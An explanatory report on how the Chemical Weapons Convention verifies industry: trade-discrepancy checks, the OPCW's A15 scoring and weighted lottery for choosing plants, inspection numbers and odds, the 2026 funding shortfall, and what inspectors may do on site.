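For each Schedule 3 chemical, governments break down their national import and export totals by partner country. The declarations for 2023 recorded about 569,000 tonnes of trade in Schedule 3 chemicals, involving 124 member states, and about 9,300 tonnes in Schedule 2 chemicals.

Stricter rules apply to sales to countries outside the treaty. Since 2000 the Convention has banned exports of Schedule 2 chemicals to these countries, with exceptions such as dilute mixtures. It allows exports of Schedule 3 chemicals if the exporting government first obtains an *end-use certificate* from the government of the receiving country. The certificate must state that the chemicals will be used only for permitted purposes and will not be transferred again, and give their types and quantities, their end uses, and the names and addresses of the end users. The Conference later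 exempted consumer goods packaged for retail sale and mixtures with 30 per cent or less of a Schedule 3 chemical from the certificate requirement.

For 2023, seven members reported exporting four Schedule 3 chemicals to three non-members. The end-use certificate names the user and includes a written promise, which the exporting government can check against what it knows of the buyer. But the promise comes from a government that the treaty does not bind, and the OPCW has no right to inspect the user.

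### Matching exports with imports

Trade figures are easier to check than production figures because two governments report them independently, and the Technical Secretariat compares the two reports. For Schedule 3 chemicals, it records a *transfer discrepancy* if the two totals differ by more than 30 tonnes, or if one government reports more than 30 tonnes and the other reports nothing.

Suppose a country called Arland exports triethanolamine to a country called Bresia. The OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) describes all the kinds of errors in this example.

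| Shipment | Arland's export figure (tonnes) | Bresia's import figure (tonnes) | Cause of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tonnes, pure | 200 | 200 | None |
| 100 tonnes of a mixture that is 40 per cent triethanolamine | 40 | 100 | Bresia counted the whole mixture |
| 100 tonnes, sent on 28 December and received on 6 January | 100 | 0 | Bresia will count it next year |
| 80 tonnes that passed through Bresia to a third country | 80 | 0 | Arland named the transit country as the destination |
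| 50 tonnes under the customs code of a similar, unscheduled chemical | 50 | 0 | Bresia's importer misidentified the chemical |
| Total | 470 | 300 | |

The totals differ by 170 tonnes, so the Secretariat writes to both governments. Arland finds the transit error and lowers its figure to 390. Bresia corrects the mixture and customs code errors, which brings its figure to 290. The remaining difference of 100 tonnes is the December shipment. Neither government has to amend its declaration for that shipment, and the Secretariat deducts it from the discrepancies for both years.

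Errors can also offset each other. The mixture error added 60 tonnes to Bresia's total and the customs error removed 50. If these had been the only two mistakes, the totals would have differed by 10 tonnes and nobody would have asked about the difference.

Some differences remain even when both governments follow their own rules. The 30-tonne threshold applies to a country's total trade in a chemical, but some governments apply it to each company. If four traders in Arland each export 25 tonnes to Bresia and Arland collects figures only from firms above 30, Arland reports nothing, while Bresia reports 100 tonnes. The treaty also allows governments to count mixtures more dilute than those it requires them to count, which produces a gap with any partner that does not. Other differences come from misread figures, since "1,500 tonnes" means one and a half tonnes in countries that use a decimal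 comma.

For years governments did not agree on what counted as an import or an export. The World Trade Organization notes that the Conference settled on definitions for declarations in 2008 to reduce the number of mismatches. The definitions exclude goods in transit. Mismatches continued, and when the OPCW (2017) reviewed governments' explanations for those of 2015, the most common was that countries had implemented the Conference's decisions differently.

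In 2023, the latest year with a published count, 567 of the 807 transfers of Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals above the thresholds showed discrepancies. That was 70 per cent, and the discrepancies involved 89 states. The rate was almost the same in 2019. *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022), from the Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, gives the OPCW's figures for that year as 581 out of 817, or 71 per cent.

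The OPCW states that it follows up the discrepancies with governments, but its annual report does not give the number they resolved. A government can also reply without explaining the discrepancy. If it checks its records and finds no error, it can select "not identified" as the cause, which confirms its original figure. If the other government does the same, the two figures continue to disagree.

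### How the OPCW protects business data

The treaty keeps declarations sparse and restricts who may read them. Its Confidentiality Annex lets each government mark its submissions as confidential, and the OPCW classifies confidential information as restricted, protected or highly protected. OPCW staff may see only what their work requires, and they sign secrecy agreements that continue for five years after they leave. In 2025, 127 countries reported that their own laws fully protected confidential information, and nine reported partial protection.

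Governments can send declarations through the Secure Information Exchange, an encrypted online system, or deliver them by hand. By the end of May 2025, 43 states had used the online system for their 2024 declarations, about half of those that had filed. Governments that write about a trade mismatch by ordinary email must use a code and leave out the other country's name. The OPCW expanded its guidance on this in its 2022 handbook revision.

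Classification can extend well beyond trade secrets. One of the eight countries that declared chemical weapons asked for its name to be classified as "highly protected", and the OPCW still calls it "a State Party" in its annual reports.

Secrecy makes it harder to find undeclared plants. Member governments can check the lists of declared sites against their own information, but journalists, researchers and rival firms can't see the lists, even though a competitor might be the first to notice that a plant was missing.

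### Firms that never register

The National Authority has the best chance of finding an unregistered firm, because it can use customs data, permits and local knowledge. How good that chance is depends on its staff and powers, which vary greatly between countries. The treaty does not require the Technical Secretariat to check declarations against an independent list of the world's chemical plants, and routine inspections cover only declared sites.

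Trade figures show the Secretariat some of the activity that states do not declare. By the end of 2024, only 88 states had declared any activities for 2023, but declarations showed 124 states taking part in Schedule 3 trade that year. At least 36 states must therefore have been counted because a trading partner named them. Most of them may have had nothing to declare, since a country that imports 30 tonnes or less of each chemical does not have to report it. But a trading partner's declarations would also show a producer's exports, even if the producer's own government did not know the firm existed.

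Comparing trade figures can help find an unregistered firm only if its chemical crosses a border. Suppose an unregistered firm makes 500 tonnes of triethanolamine a year and exports all of it to one country. The importing government should report 500 tonnes, and if the exporting government reports none, the Secretariat will ask why. The Secretariat will know only the country and the chemical, so local officials will have to find the firm. The mismatch may not stand out, because it will be one of more than 500 that year, many of them caused by differences in counting rules. If the firm had instead made 500 tonnes of phosgene and used it all in its own plant, there would be no trade figures to compare.

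This check does not cover most plants in the lightest tier, because governments do not declare trade in unscheduled chemicals. An unregistered OCPF could export its entire output without producing a discrepancy. Open-weight AI models would be closer to this case than to triethanolamine. A website that hosts a model can count downloads, but nobody reports the same transfers from the receiving end, and a fine-tuner can pass on copies that the website cannot count.

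The system is therefore much better at keeping track of firms that have registered than at finding those that have not. An honest firm that has overlooked the rules may stay off the list for years until an official happens to contact it. A firm that wants to stay hidden can use its chemicals within the country or make only unscheduled ones. Finding it then depends on its own government, or on another government that suspects it and requests a challenge inspection.

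## How plant sites are chosen for inspection

Inspectors visit only a small part of the declared industry each year. In 2024 OPCW teams visited 137 of the 4,441 OCPFs and 10 of the 374 Schedule 3 sites that were above the inspection thresholds at the end of the year, about 3 per cent of each group. The value of the visits therefore depends heavily on how the Technical Secretariat picks the sites, and governments have never fully agreed on how it should pick them.

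### The treaty's weighted lottery

Part IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* requires the Secretariat to choose OCPFs at random. Three things are supposed to affect a site's chances: a fair geographical spread of inspections, the information the Secretariat has about the site, and proposals by States Parties.

The weighted lottery addresses the negotiators' worries about wasted visits and a biased Secretariat. The Secretariat can make a pesticide plant more likely to be selected than a solvent plant, but no official chooses which firm to inspect.

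The annex also limits how often inspectors may come. No site may receive more than two inspections a year under the OCPF rules, although this does not restrict challenge inspections. Each country also has a yearly ceiling, which covers its Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs together. If N is the number of sites the country has declared in these two tiers, the ceiling is:

min(3 + 0.05N, 20)

A country with 60 sites can therefore receive at most 3 + 3 = 6 inspections. The limit reaches 20 at 340 sites and stays at 20 for countries with more.

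| Sites declared | Most inspections in a year | Largest share of sites inspected |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 20% |
| 60 | 6 | 10% |
| 200 | 13 | 6.5% |
| 340 | 20 | 5.9% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 2% |

The ceiling keeps countries with big chemical industries from hosting nearly all the inspections, but it also means that inspectors visit the smallest share of sites in the largest industries. If a country's industry grows from 500 sites to 1,000, the maximum chance that any one site is inspected falls by half.

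### How the Secretariat scores a site

In 2000, the year OCPF inspections could begin, the Secretariat developed a formula called A14 to estimate how relevant each site was to the Convention. A revision in 2011 changed one of its five factors and renamed it A15. The OPCW's *Initiative by the Director-General on a Methodology* (2011) gives the values:

| Factor | Value |
|---|---|
| Plants making unscheduled discrete organic chemicals | The number of plants |
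| Total output of the site | 3 for 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes a year; 1 for less or more |
| PSF plants | 7 if the site has at least one; 1 if it has none |
| Product group | 1, 3 or 7, depending on the code |
| Last inspection | 1 if there was none in the past ten years; otherwise the number of years since, divided by ten |

The score is essentially the product of these factors. A site with one plant, a small output, no PSF plant and a low-weight product group scores 1. Adding a PSF plant raises a score at least sevenfold, and so does moving from the lowest-weight product groups to the highest. The four product group codes with the highest weight include those for pharmaceuticals and pesticides. The Secretariat set these weights in 2011 based on which kinds of site its inspectors had found relevant.

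The middle output range probably gets the highest value because it is typical of versatile plants that make many products in batches. A site that produces hundreds of thousands of tonnes a year is more likely to run equipment built for one bulk chemical.

All of this information comes from the declaration or the Secretariat's inspection records. Two ambassadors who led consultations on the 2011 revision recommended better targeting without requiring governments to declare more. Weaknesses in the declaration therefore carry over to the score. For example, a site whose only PSF output is 25 tonnes each of six chemicals gets a 1 for the PSF factor, while a site that makes the same 150 tonnes as a single chemical at one plant gets a 7.

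Late declarations also distort the draw, because the Secretariat may have to use old data or leave a new site out altogether.

### From scores to a draw

The Secretariat used A14 scores in a method that it introduced in 2007, known by its document number, S/641, and applied to inspections from 2008 to 2011. It put all the sites that inspectors had never visited into a single pool and combined each site's score with a geographical weight. In 2008 the treaty's second review conference noted that it would be desirable to direct inspections towards more relevant plants, and the Executive Council repeated the point in 2010. The revised method, S/962, has been in force since January 2012. It works as follows:

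1. Divide each country's never-inspected sites into thirds by A15 score. The highest third goes into pool A, the middle third into pool B and the lowest into pool C. Sites that inspectors have already visited go into pool D.
2. Merge the national pools into four worldwide pools.
3. Set aside some of the year's inspections for repeat visits in pool D. Take 85 per cent of the rest from pool A, 10 per cent from pool B and 5 per cent from pool C.
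4. Within each pool, give every country a chance of being drawn, based half on geography and half on relevance.
5. Divide each country's chance among its sites, and draw.

Pools A, B and C are about the same size, so a site in pool A is on average about 17 times as likely to be selected as one in pool C. But each country's sites are divided into thirds separately, so a country whose sites all score low still has about a third of them in pool A, alongside much more relevant sites from other countries.

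The fourth step needs some arithmetic. If a country has *n* sites in a pool and their scores add up to *S*, it receives:

- geographical points: 1 + √*n* / 2
- technical points: 1 + √*S* / 2

Its share of each kind of point is its own points divided by the total for all countries in the pool. Its chance in a single draw is the average of the two shares. Suppose that pool A contained sites from only two countries, Arland and Bresia, and that every site scored 100:

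| | Arland | Bresia |
|---|---|---|
| Sites in the pool | 100 | 4 |
| Geographical points | 6 | 2 |
| Geographical share | 75% | 25% |
| Sum of scores | 10,000 | 400 |
| Technical points | 51 | 11 |
| Technical share | 82.3% | 17.7% |
| Country's chance in one draw | 78.6% | 21.4% |
| Chance of each site in one draw | 0.79% | 5.3% |

Arland has 25 times as many sites as Bresia but less than four times the chance of an inspection, so each site in Bresia is nearly seven times as likely to be chosen for inspection as a site in Arland. Most of this difference comes from the square roots, which apply to both the relevance and geographical halves of the calculation.

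Within a country, all sites share the geographical half equally, and only the technical half depends on their scores. Suppose that Arland's scores vary but still add up to 10,000. A site that scores 200 then has a 1.2 per cent chance in each draw, which is less than three times the 0.42 per cent chance of a site that scores 10, even though its score is 20 times as high.

Some sites are in both the Schedule 3 and the OCPF draws. If inspectors have visited such a site under either set of rules, the OPCW counts it as inspected in both draws, which makes another visit less likely.

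### How well the method finds relevant sites

The OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2023) assesses the plan for 2022. The Secretariat drew up a full plan of 162 OCPF inspections, although that year's budget covered only 110. About 70 per cent of inspections came from pool A, the share left from the 85 per cent after allowing for repeat visits. The median score was 55 in pool A, 9 in pool B and 1 in pool C. Sites that scored 100 or more made up 22 per cent of all inspectable sites and 40 per cent of the planned inspections.

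So the method does favour relevant sites, but almost entirely through the pools. Within a pool, the OPCW found, the score has little or no effect on which sites come up. Its figures for pool A in 2022 were:

| A15 score | Share of inspectable sites in pool A | Share of sites chosen from pool A |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | 14% | 25% |
| 10 to under 100 | 49% | 33% |
| 100 or more | 37% | 42% |

The least relevant sites were over-represented, and the pattern was similar in 2021. A likely reason is how the national thirds interact with the geographical points. A site that scores under 10 can be in pool A only if it is among the highest-scoring in its country. Many countries where such a low score is enough probably have few plants, which gives each of their sites a good chance of being drawn, as in Bresia.

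Targeting has also fallen short of the OPCW's 2011 forecast that 54 per cent of inspections would go to sites scoring 100 or more. The two figures are based on different declarations, so the comparison is rough. But some decline was predictable, because most first inspections take place at sites in pool A, and each one moves the site into pool D. The OPCW nevertheless concluded that the method met its aim of better targeting without extra declarations. That conclusion is fair if the method is compared with an unweighted lottery, though the detailed scoring contributes much less than the division into thirds.

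Chance also has a large effect on how many inspections each country receives. Countries with between 105 and 160 OCPFs were due to receive from two to nine inspections in 2022.

By 2022, more than half of the 79 countries with inspectable OCPFs had no sites left in pool A, and the Secretariat expected that within a few years only four or five countries would have many uninspected sites. Those countries have the largest industries, so the ceiling will limit inspections there to at most 20 a year in each country, or 100 across five, including Schedule 3 sites. Most inspections elsewhere will have to be repeat visits.

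Repeat visits already make up a larger share of OCPF inspections than they once did. From 2005 to 2011 the Secretariat reserved 5 per cent of these inspections for repeat visits. The plan for 2020 included 34 repeat visits among 169 OCPF inspections, or 20 per cent. Some governments complained that inspectors were returning to the same plants too soon. In 2019 the Secretariat changed its selection method to make quick returns less likely, although they can still happen. A repeat visit to a multi-purpose plant can be worthwhile because the plant may be making different products than it was at the first visit.

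### Geography, relevance and the missing third factor

The Executive Council's guidelines of 2011 ask for inspections in at least half of the countries with inspectable industrial sites, and preferably in 60 per cent. The plan for 2022 reached 42 of 79, or 53 per cent. By region, the plan compared with the number of plants as follows:

| Regional group | Share of inspectable OCPFs | Share of planned inspections |
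|---|---|---|
| Asia | 59% | 51% |
| Western Europe and others | 31% | 32% |
| Eastern Europe and Latin America together | 9% | 16% |
| Africa | 1% | 1% |

The ceiling contributes to Asia's lower share. Before the Secretariat applied it, the number of sites drawn in each country had a correlation of 0.98 with the size of the country's industry. The correlation fell to 0.89 after the Secretariat reassigned inspections above a country's ceiling to other countries, in the order of the draw.

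Governments have practical reasons to want different balances between relevance and geography. If relevance were the only criterion, inspectors would concentrate on the few countries with large pharmaceutical and pesticide industries. Firms there would bear most of the disruption, and their governments might feel under suspicion for having an advanced industry. If geography counted for much more, a country with four harmless plants would receive inspectors almost every year, while hundreds of versatile plants elsewhere went uninspected.

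Security arguments also support both sides. A plant that already works with phosphorus and fluorine could switch to nerve agents more easily than most. But a government that wanted chemical weapons would not need a large industry to make them, so a system that overlooked small producers would leave an obvious gap.

The third factor, proposals by States Parties, has never been used. The Conference of the States Parties was supposed to decide the basis for these proposals in the treaty's third year, before OCPF inspections began. The 2011 method leaves proposals out, so the OPCW describes it as an interim measure, and it was still interim in 2023.

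Agreement is difficult because proposing a visit to another country's plant comes close to accusing that country, and a government could use proposals to trouble a rival or a commercial competitor. The annex suggests that proposals might be organised by region, which would reduce these problems a little. But proposals are the only one of the three factors that could bring in knowledge from outside the declarations, such as a suspicious purchase that another government has noticed. Without them, a government that has doubts about a site cannot make the site more likely to be selected. It can ask the other government to explain, or take the much more serious step of demanding a challenge inspection. No country requested a challenge inspection in 2024.

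### How many inspections take place

The Conference sets the number of inspections through the OPCW's programme and budget. The yearly totals below cover all four tiers of industry and come from the OPCW, with those from 2025 onwards taken from its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026).

| Year | Industry inspections |
|---|---|
| 2015 to 2019 | 241 each year |
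| 2020 | 82 |
| 2021 | 80 |
| 2022 | 160 |
| 2023 | 196 |
| 2024 | 200 |
| 2025 | 200 |
| 2026 | 210 planned |
| 2027 | 241 planned |

The 200 inspections in 2025 took place in 39 countries and covered 11 Schedule 1 facilities, 49 Schedule 2 sites, 10 Schedule 3 sites and 130 OCPFs. This was equivalent to 39 per cent of the Schedule 1 facilities and 21 per cent of the Schedule 2 sites that were inspectable at the end of 2024, but only 2.7 per cent of the Schedule 3 sites and 2.9 per cent of the OCPFs.

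Inspections in the lighter tiers also take less staff time. In 2024 an OCPF inspection took about eight inspector-days on average and a Schedule 2 inspection took 18, so dropping one Schedule 2 inspection would free enough time for two OCPF inspections. The Secretariat reduces travel by sending a team to more than one site on the same trip, which it did 54 times in 2024.

The plan for 2027 would return inspections to their pre-pandemic level. If OCPFs kept their share of the total, inspectors would visit about 157 of them, or 3.5 per cent. The inspectorate would have a fifth more work, but the chance of inspection at any one plant would rise only slightly.

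#### The funding crisis of 2026

In March 2026 the Director-General told the Executive Council that worsening security, rising travel costs and restrictions in several countries might prevent the Secretariat from completing the 2026 plan. Late payments by member states had already forced the OPCW to draw €3 million from its working capital in 2025.

Deutsch (2026), in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, reported that by November the OPCW's shortfall had grown to a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid its full contribution. The new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told staff that operational activities would pause in December. Work to destroy banned munitions in Syria was also at risk.

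Sputnik, a Russian state media outlet, put the arrears at about €20 million in its Chinese-language report *禁止化学武器组织总干事：财务陷入困境 可能自12月1日起暂停部分工作* (2026). It quoted Dallafior as saying that the order applied to every branch of the Secretariat and that the pause would be used to reconsider the plans for 2027.

If every branch paused its work, the teams that inspect industry would stop too. In 2025 they carried out 46 inspections between the Executive Council's October session and the end of the year, or roughly 16 a month. At that rate, a December without inspections would remove about 16 of the 210 planned for 2026. If the pause continued into 2027, each month would remove about 20 of the 241 planned for that year.

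### The chance of a visit

Suppose that inspectors visit *n* of *N* sites each year and that every site has the same chance, whatever happened in earlier years. A site avoids a visit in one year with probability 1 − *n*/*N*, and avoids one for *k* years in a row with that probability multiplied by itself *k* times. The chance of at least one visit within *k* years is therefore:

1 − (1 − *n*/*N*)^*k*

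The first two rows use the 2025 inspections and the number of inspectable sites at the end of 2024. The third assumes the increase planned for 2027, and the last two show hypothetical countries that receive as many inspections as the ceiling allows.

| Case | 1 year | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCPF (130 of 4,441) | 2.9% | 14% | 26% | 45% |
| Schedule 3 site (10 of 374) | 2.7% | 13% | 24% | 42% |
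| OCPF at the planned 2027 level (157 of 4,441) | 3.5% | 16% | 30% | 51% |
| Country with 60 sites (6 of 60) | 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% |
| Country with 1,000 sites (20 of 1,000) | 2% | 10% | 18% | 33% |

At the 2025 rate, an average OCPF would have an even chance of being inspected within about 23 years, but few sites have average odds. If one in six inspections is a repeat visit, 130 inspections include about 108 first visits, and only five or six of those go to pool C. A low-scoring site in a large country could easily operate for its whole life without being inspected.

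### Visits, detection and deterrence

A visit can miss a violation. Inspectors normally have no more than 24 hours at an OCPF, the government gets at least five days' notice, and a plant might make a prohibited chemical for only a few weeks a year. If a visit has a probability *d* of exposing a violation, the yearly chance of detection is *d* times *n*/*N*. Nobody knows the value of *d*. If it were one in four, an OCPF that broke the rules for ten years would have a 26 per cent chance of a visit but only a 7 per cent chance of detection.

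Even a risk of a few per cent a year might deter a government, because inspectors who found a nerve agent at a pesticide plant could expose an entire weapons programme. The risk also grows with the size of the programme. Over five years, the chance that inspectors would visit at least one of the plants involved would be 14 per cent if a government used a single declared OCPF and about 77 per cent if it used ten. A government could reduce this risk by concentrating the work at one site, but it would then have less capacity and more to lose if inspectors came.

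Randomness helps because any plant might be inspected. If inspectors went only to the highest-scoring plants, a government could hide illegal production in a plant with a low score. The OPCW kept some inspections for pools B and C partly for this reason, and described the 85/10/5 split as a balance between targeting and deterrence.

But governments can influence the odds, because the scoring formula is public and relies on what they declare. A government that omitted a PSF plant from its declaration and chose an innocuous product code might move a site from pool A to pool C, making a visit about 17 times less likely. The false declaration would itself break the treaty. Inspectors might notice it if they came, and so might other member states, which can ask for the lists of OCPFs. A simpler tactic is to wait until after an inspection, when the site moves to pool D with a reduced score and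 its operator can expect a few years without another visit. This rule protects honest firms from repeated disruption, but a dishonest firm could use those years to begin prohibited work.

Random selection cannot deter anyone from keeping a plant off the list, because an undeclared plant cannot be selected. Declaring a plant used for weapons would raise its yearly chance of a routine inspection from zero to about 3 per cent. A government that planned to cheat would therefore have little reason to declare it, unless other countries were likely to notice the omission.

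An announced pause in inspections weakens deterrence in a similar way. When the Secretariat publicly suspends its operations for December, every operator knows that inspectors are unlikely to arrive that month. If it instead carried out 16 fewer inspections over a year without saying when, every site would still face some risk of inspection each month.

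## What inspectors may do at a plant

Inspectors at an OCPF picked by the draw aim to check that its activities match the declaration and that no Schedule 1 chemical is present. For the second aim, Part IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention emphasizes production above all. Neither aim requires inspectors to trace the plant's products after they are sold.

### From the notice to the final report

The inspection team starts preparing in The Hague, where it studies the site's earlier declarations and drafts an inspection plan, according to an OPCW fact sheet reprinted in NACWC's *Chemical Industry Inspections*, an Indian training manual for the officials who escort inspectors. The Director-General signs a mandate that states the inspection's aims and lists the equipment, and the team may not go beyond it.

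The Technical Secretariat must notify the government at least 120 hours before the team reaches the plant, and the government has one hour to acknowledge. The notice lists the site, the inspectors and the point of entry, usually an airport. In the sample notice in the Indian manual, the Secretariat announces four inspectors with about 150 kilograms of equipment and requests two interpreters. In the sample mandate, the team leader brings an analytical chemist, a specialist in chemical production technology and one in production logistics.

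The government then tells the firm. In Britain the National Authority (UKNA) telephones the site as soon as it hears from the OPCW, according to UKNA's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide for firms. Officials meet the team at the airport, read the mandate and compare the equipment with an approved list. They may refuse any item that does not match its description or lacks the right papers. They must help the team reach the plant within 12 hours of landing.

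Plant staff give inspectors a briefing of up to three hours, though UKNA finds that one hour is usually enough. Inspectors rely heavily on it because they learn little from the declaration about how the plant works. Staff explain the layout, the products, the basis of the declaration, the safety rules and any scheduled chemicals in stock. They can also point out what they consider confidential.

The team may then ask for a tour to help it settle its plan. The inspection period may last no more than 24 hours unless both sides agree to extend it. It starts when the briefing ends, so the tour counts toward the limit if it is part of the inspection but not if it is part of the briefing. The OPCW's report form allows for either.

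Inspectors could ask to work through the night, but UKNA reports that they try to keep to the site's normal hours. If an inspection begins at noon at a site that works from nine to five, the team has eight working hours before the limit expires, five that day and three the next morning. Under the Indian checklist, the team splits in two to save time, with one group walking through the plant while the other reads records.

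After the inspection the team has up to another 24 hours to write its preliminary findings and discuss them with the government and the firm. The form for OCPFs sets each declared item beside what the inspectors verified:

- the site's name, owner and location
- the product group codes
- the range for total output
- the number of plants, and how many of them make PSF chemicals
- the output range of each PSF plant

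The form also lists the buildings visited, the people interviewed, the records reviewed and any samples, and describes how well the government cooperated. The firm can point out errors and trade secrets in the draft. A government representative countersigns the report, but only to show that the government has taken note of it. Before the team leaves a British site, officials check that it has erased its computers' hard drives and is taking no documents without the firm's consent.

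The inspectors have ten days to prepare a final report, which places any discrepancies in one of three categories. For minor errors, such as a wrong address or product code, the OPCW usually recommends a correction in the next declaration. A more serious error, such as an undeclared plant, is classed as an "issue requiring further attention". The most serious category, an "uncertainty", means that missing records or restricted access prevented the team from verifying something essential, such as the absence of Schedule 1 chemicals.

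### What the inspectors look at

UKNA tells firms to expect requests to see production plants, control rooms, laboratories, warehouses, workshops, waste treatment areas and first-aid rooms. Inspectors may also ask to see pilot plants and disused ones. In a production plant they note the number, size and material of the reactors, their operating temperatures and pressures, and whether the equipment serves one product or many. They also look at ventilation filters, vapour detectors, fencing and medical supplies.

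A plant's equipment is useful evidence because it reflects the hazards of the chemicals handled there. Corrosion-resistant reactors and filtered ventilation are normal in much of the chemical industry, so their presence proves little, but inspectors can ask whether they suit the declared product. An operator who declared a mild solvent but protected workers as if they handled something far more poisonous would have to explain why. A lack of such protection makes it less plausible that the plant makes a nerve agent. The comparison is harder at a multi-purpose plant, where the same equipment may suit dozens of legitimate products.

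Inspectors can also learn from a plant's waste. Chemical reactions leave by-products, which the plant has to treat, burn or send away. The type and amount of waste should fit the process that staff described in the briefing.

Inspectors can use records to check quantities. Suppose a plant reports making 900 tonnes of a product last year. It began the year with 40 tonnes in stock, dispatched 850 and ended with 60, so 30 of its 940 tonnes are unaccounted for. They may have been waste or a bad batch, and inspectors could ask. But the plant declared only a range, under 1,000 tonnes, which is correct whatever happened to the 30. The same gap would matter much more at a Schedule 2 site, where inspectors also check for diversion.

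According to UKNA, inspectors prepare a full material balance at Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 sites, but at an OCPF they only need to verify the total amount produced. The review covers the previous calendar year and the current year to date, except at Schedule 2 sites, where it goes back three years.

Inspectors may interview any employee, with a government representative present. If the government objects that a question is irrelevant and the team leader disagrees, the leader can put the question in writing. The team may report any refusal to answer. Inspectors may not operate the plant's equipment, and they rely on site staff or officials to take photographs.

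### Limits on access

The general rules in the treaty text published by the OPCW give inspectors "unimpeded access to the inspection site" and the right to see any records they consider relevant. The special rules for other chemical production facilities (OCPFs) are much narrower.

At the declared plants, the government may use *managed access* to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. Staff can remove papers from offices, cover equipment and log off computers. They can allow only individual inspectors into a sensitive area. They can also offer random selective access, in which inspectors examine a certain number of buildings or filing cabinets instead of all of them. The inspectors choose which ones, so the firm cannot steer them towards the harmless ones.

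A government that restricts access must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the hidden item is innocent. It might lift part of a cover, or let an inspector view a room from the doorway. UKNA advises firms to use these methods sparingly, because routine use arouses suspicion and leads to more questions.

Inspectors may request access to areas outside the declared plants to clear up an ambiguity, but they and the government must agree on the extent of that access. Under the sample mandate in the Indian manual, the team must request such access if it thinks this is necessary, for example to establish that no Schedule 1 chemical is present.

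Inspectors may see records only where they and the government agree that this will help achieve the inspection's objectives. If an ambiguity remains, an off-site laboratory may analyse samples, but only with the government's agreement.

In each case the treaty requires the government's consent, not the firm's. A cooperative government can therefore give inspectors more than the minimum, and its own law may leave the firm little choice. British firms can be prosecuted for failing to keep adequate records or for denying inspectors sufficient access. NACWC's *Verification*, a summary for firms, warns that refusing, delaying or obstructing an inspection is an offence in India. But a government that was itself hiding something could withhold its consent. Its main risk would be an "uncertainty" in the final report. UKNA says this is very rare and likely to suggest to every other member that the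 country is breaking the treaty.

### How often inspectors take samples

Sampling lets inspectors check what a plant has handled without relying on staff explanations. An employee takes the sample while inspectors watch, and the government may keep a duplicate. Inspectors normally analyse the sample on site with a gas chromatograph, which separates the chemicals in a mixture, and a mass spectrometer, which breaks each chemical into fragments whose pattern helps identify it. They compare the results with an OPCW database that held mass spectrometry data on 4,711 chemicals at the end of 2024.

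A full analysis of a sample could reveal a firm's recipes, so under managed access the government can limit the test to whether scheduled chemicals and their breakdown products are present. If samples leave the country, at least two OPCW-designated laboratories must analyse them.

Inspectors rarely take samples. They did so at 55 of 1,923 industry inspections from 2015 to 2024, or about 3 per cent, according to OPCW figures. The yearly number of inspections with sampling fell from 11 in 2015 to none in 2021 and 2022, then rose to six in 2024.

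These totals combine all tiers. UKNA notes that most sampling takes place at Schedule 2 sites, but some occurs in the lighter tiers. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero reported that Britain received one OCPF inspection with sampling in 2024 and another in 2025. Inspectors therefore took samples at between one and six of the 147 OCPFs and Schedule 3 sites they visited worldwide in 2024, or 0.7 to 4 per cent.

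The practical demands of sampling are hard to fit into a 24-hour visit, which probably helps explain why the figure is so low. Sampling usually adds two inspectors to the team. It also requires about 20 square metres of laboratory space with power and water, and the instruments may have to run overnight.

### How the three tiers compare

One difference between the tiers is the use of a *facility agreement*, a standing document between a government and the OPCW that sets out detailed inspection procedures for a particular site.

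| | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 | OCPF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Activities and quantities match the declaration; no Schedule 1 chemicals; no diversion to prohibited uses | Activities match the declaration; no Schedule 1 chemicals | The same as Schedule 3 |
| Minimum notice before arrival at the site | 48 hours | 120 hours | 120 hours |
| Maximum length, unless extended by agreement | 96 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
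| Access to records | Required, as appropriate | Only if both sides agree that it will help | Only if both sides agree that it will help |
| Access to other parts of the site | Under the facility agreement or managed access | Extent agreed between the two sides | Extent agreed between the two sides |
| Sampling | "Shall be undertaken" | "May be undertaken" | "May be undertaken" |
| Facility agreement | Yes, unless both sides agree that it is unnecessary | Only if the government requests one | Only if the government requests one |
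| Average inspector-days per inspection, 2024 | 18 | 10 | 8 |

The rules for Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs are nearly identical. The OCPF rules, in Part IX, expressly allow managed access at declared plants, while the Schedule 3 rules do not mention managed access at declared plants. The Schedule 3 rules list areas that inspectors may examine, such as feed lines, the outside of reactors and waste-handling equipment, and Part IX has no such list. These differences are probably small in practice, because governments may protect confidential information in any tier.

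The treaty requires sampling at Schedule 2 sites, but inspectors took samples at no more than five of the 42 they visited in 2024. They took samples on six inspections that year, at least one of which was at a British OCPF rather than a Schedule 2 site.

According to the OPCW fact sheet, Schedule 2 inspections include quantitative checks of records, while inspections in the two lighter tiers, Schedule 3 and other chemical production facilities (OCPFs), are more qualitative. The Indian manual's guidance for escorts describes an OCPF inspection as "usually in the nature of a site tour".

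### What a visit asks of a firm

A British OCPF can expect two to four inspectors, along with two officials from the energy ministry and a technical adviser from the government's defence laboratory at Porton Down. The firm provides one lockable room for the inspectors and, if it can, another for the officials. UKNA also asks it to supply lunch so the team can stay on site and finish sooner.

Most of a plant's work for an inspection is preparing documents and making staff available. The British checklist for OCPFs has 22 items, nine for the briefing and 13 for the inspection. They include site maps, organisation charts, production records, raw material purchases, dispatch and maintenance records, safety assessments, waste records and proof of who owns the site. The Schedule 3 checklist adds sales invoices and records of imports and exports. Sweden's export control agency, ISP, gives firms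 almost the same list in its *Inspection Preparation Advice for Schedule 3 Declarers*.

A well-run plant will already have most of these papers for tax, safety or environmental reasons, but staff still have to find them and explain how the firm calculated its declaration. UKNA recommends appointing a liaison officer, and plant and laboratory managers need to be free to answer questions. On request, UKNA officials will visit an OCPF to help it prepare before the inspectors arrive.

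India gives firms similar help. Escort officers arrive one or two days early to learn the site's confidentiality rules and work on the briefing with staff. All inspection teams enter through Delhi. The escorts' checklist includes informing customs, airport security, the state's industry department and the district magistrate.

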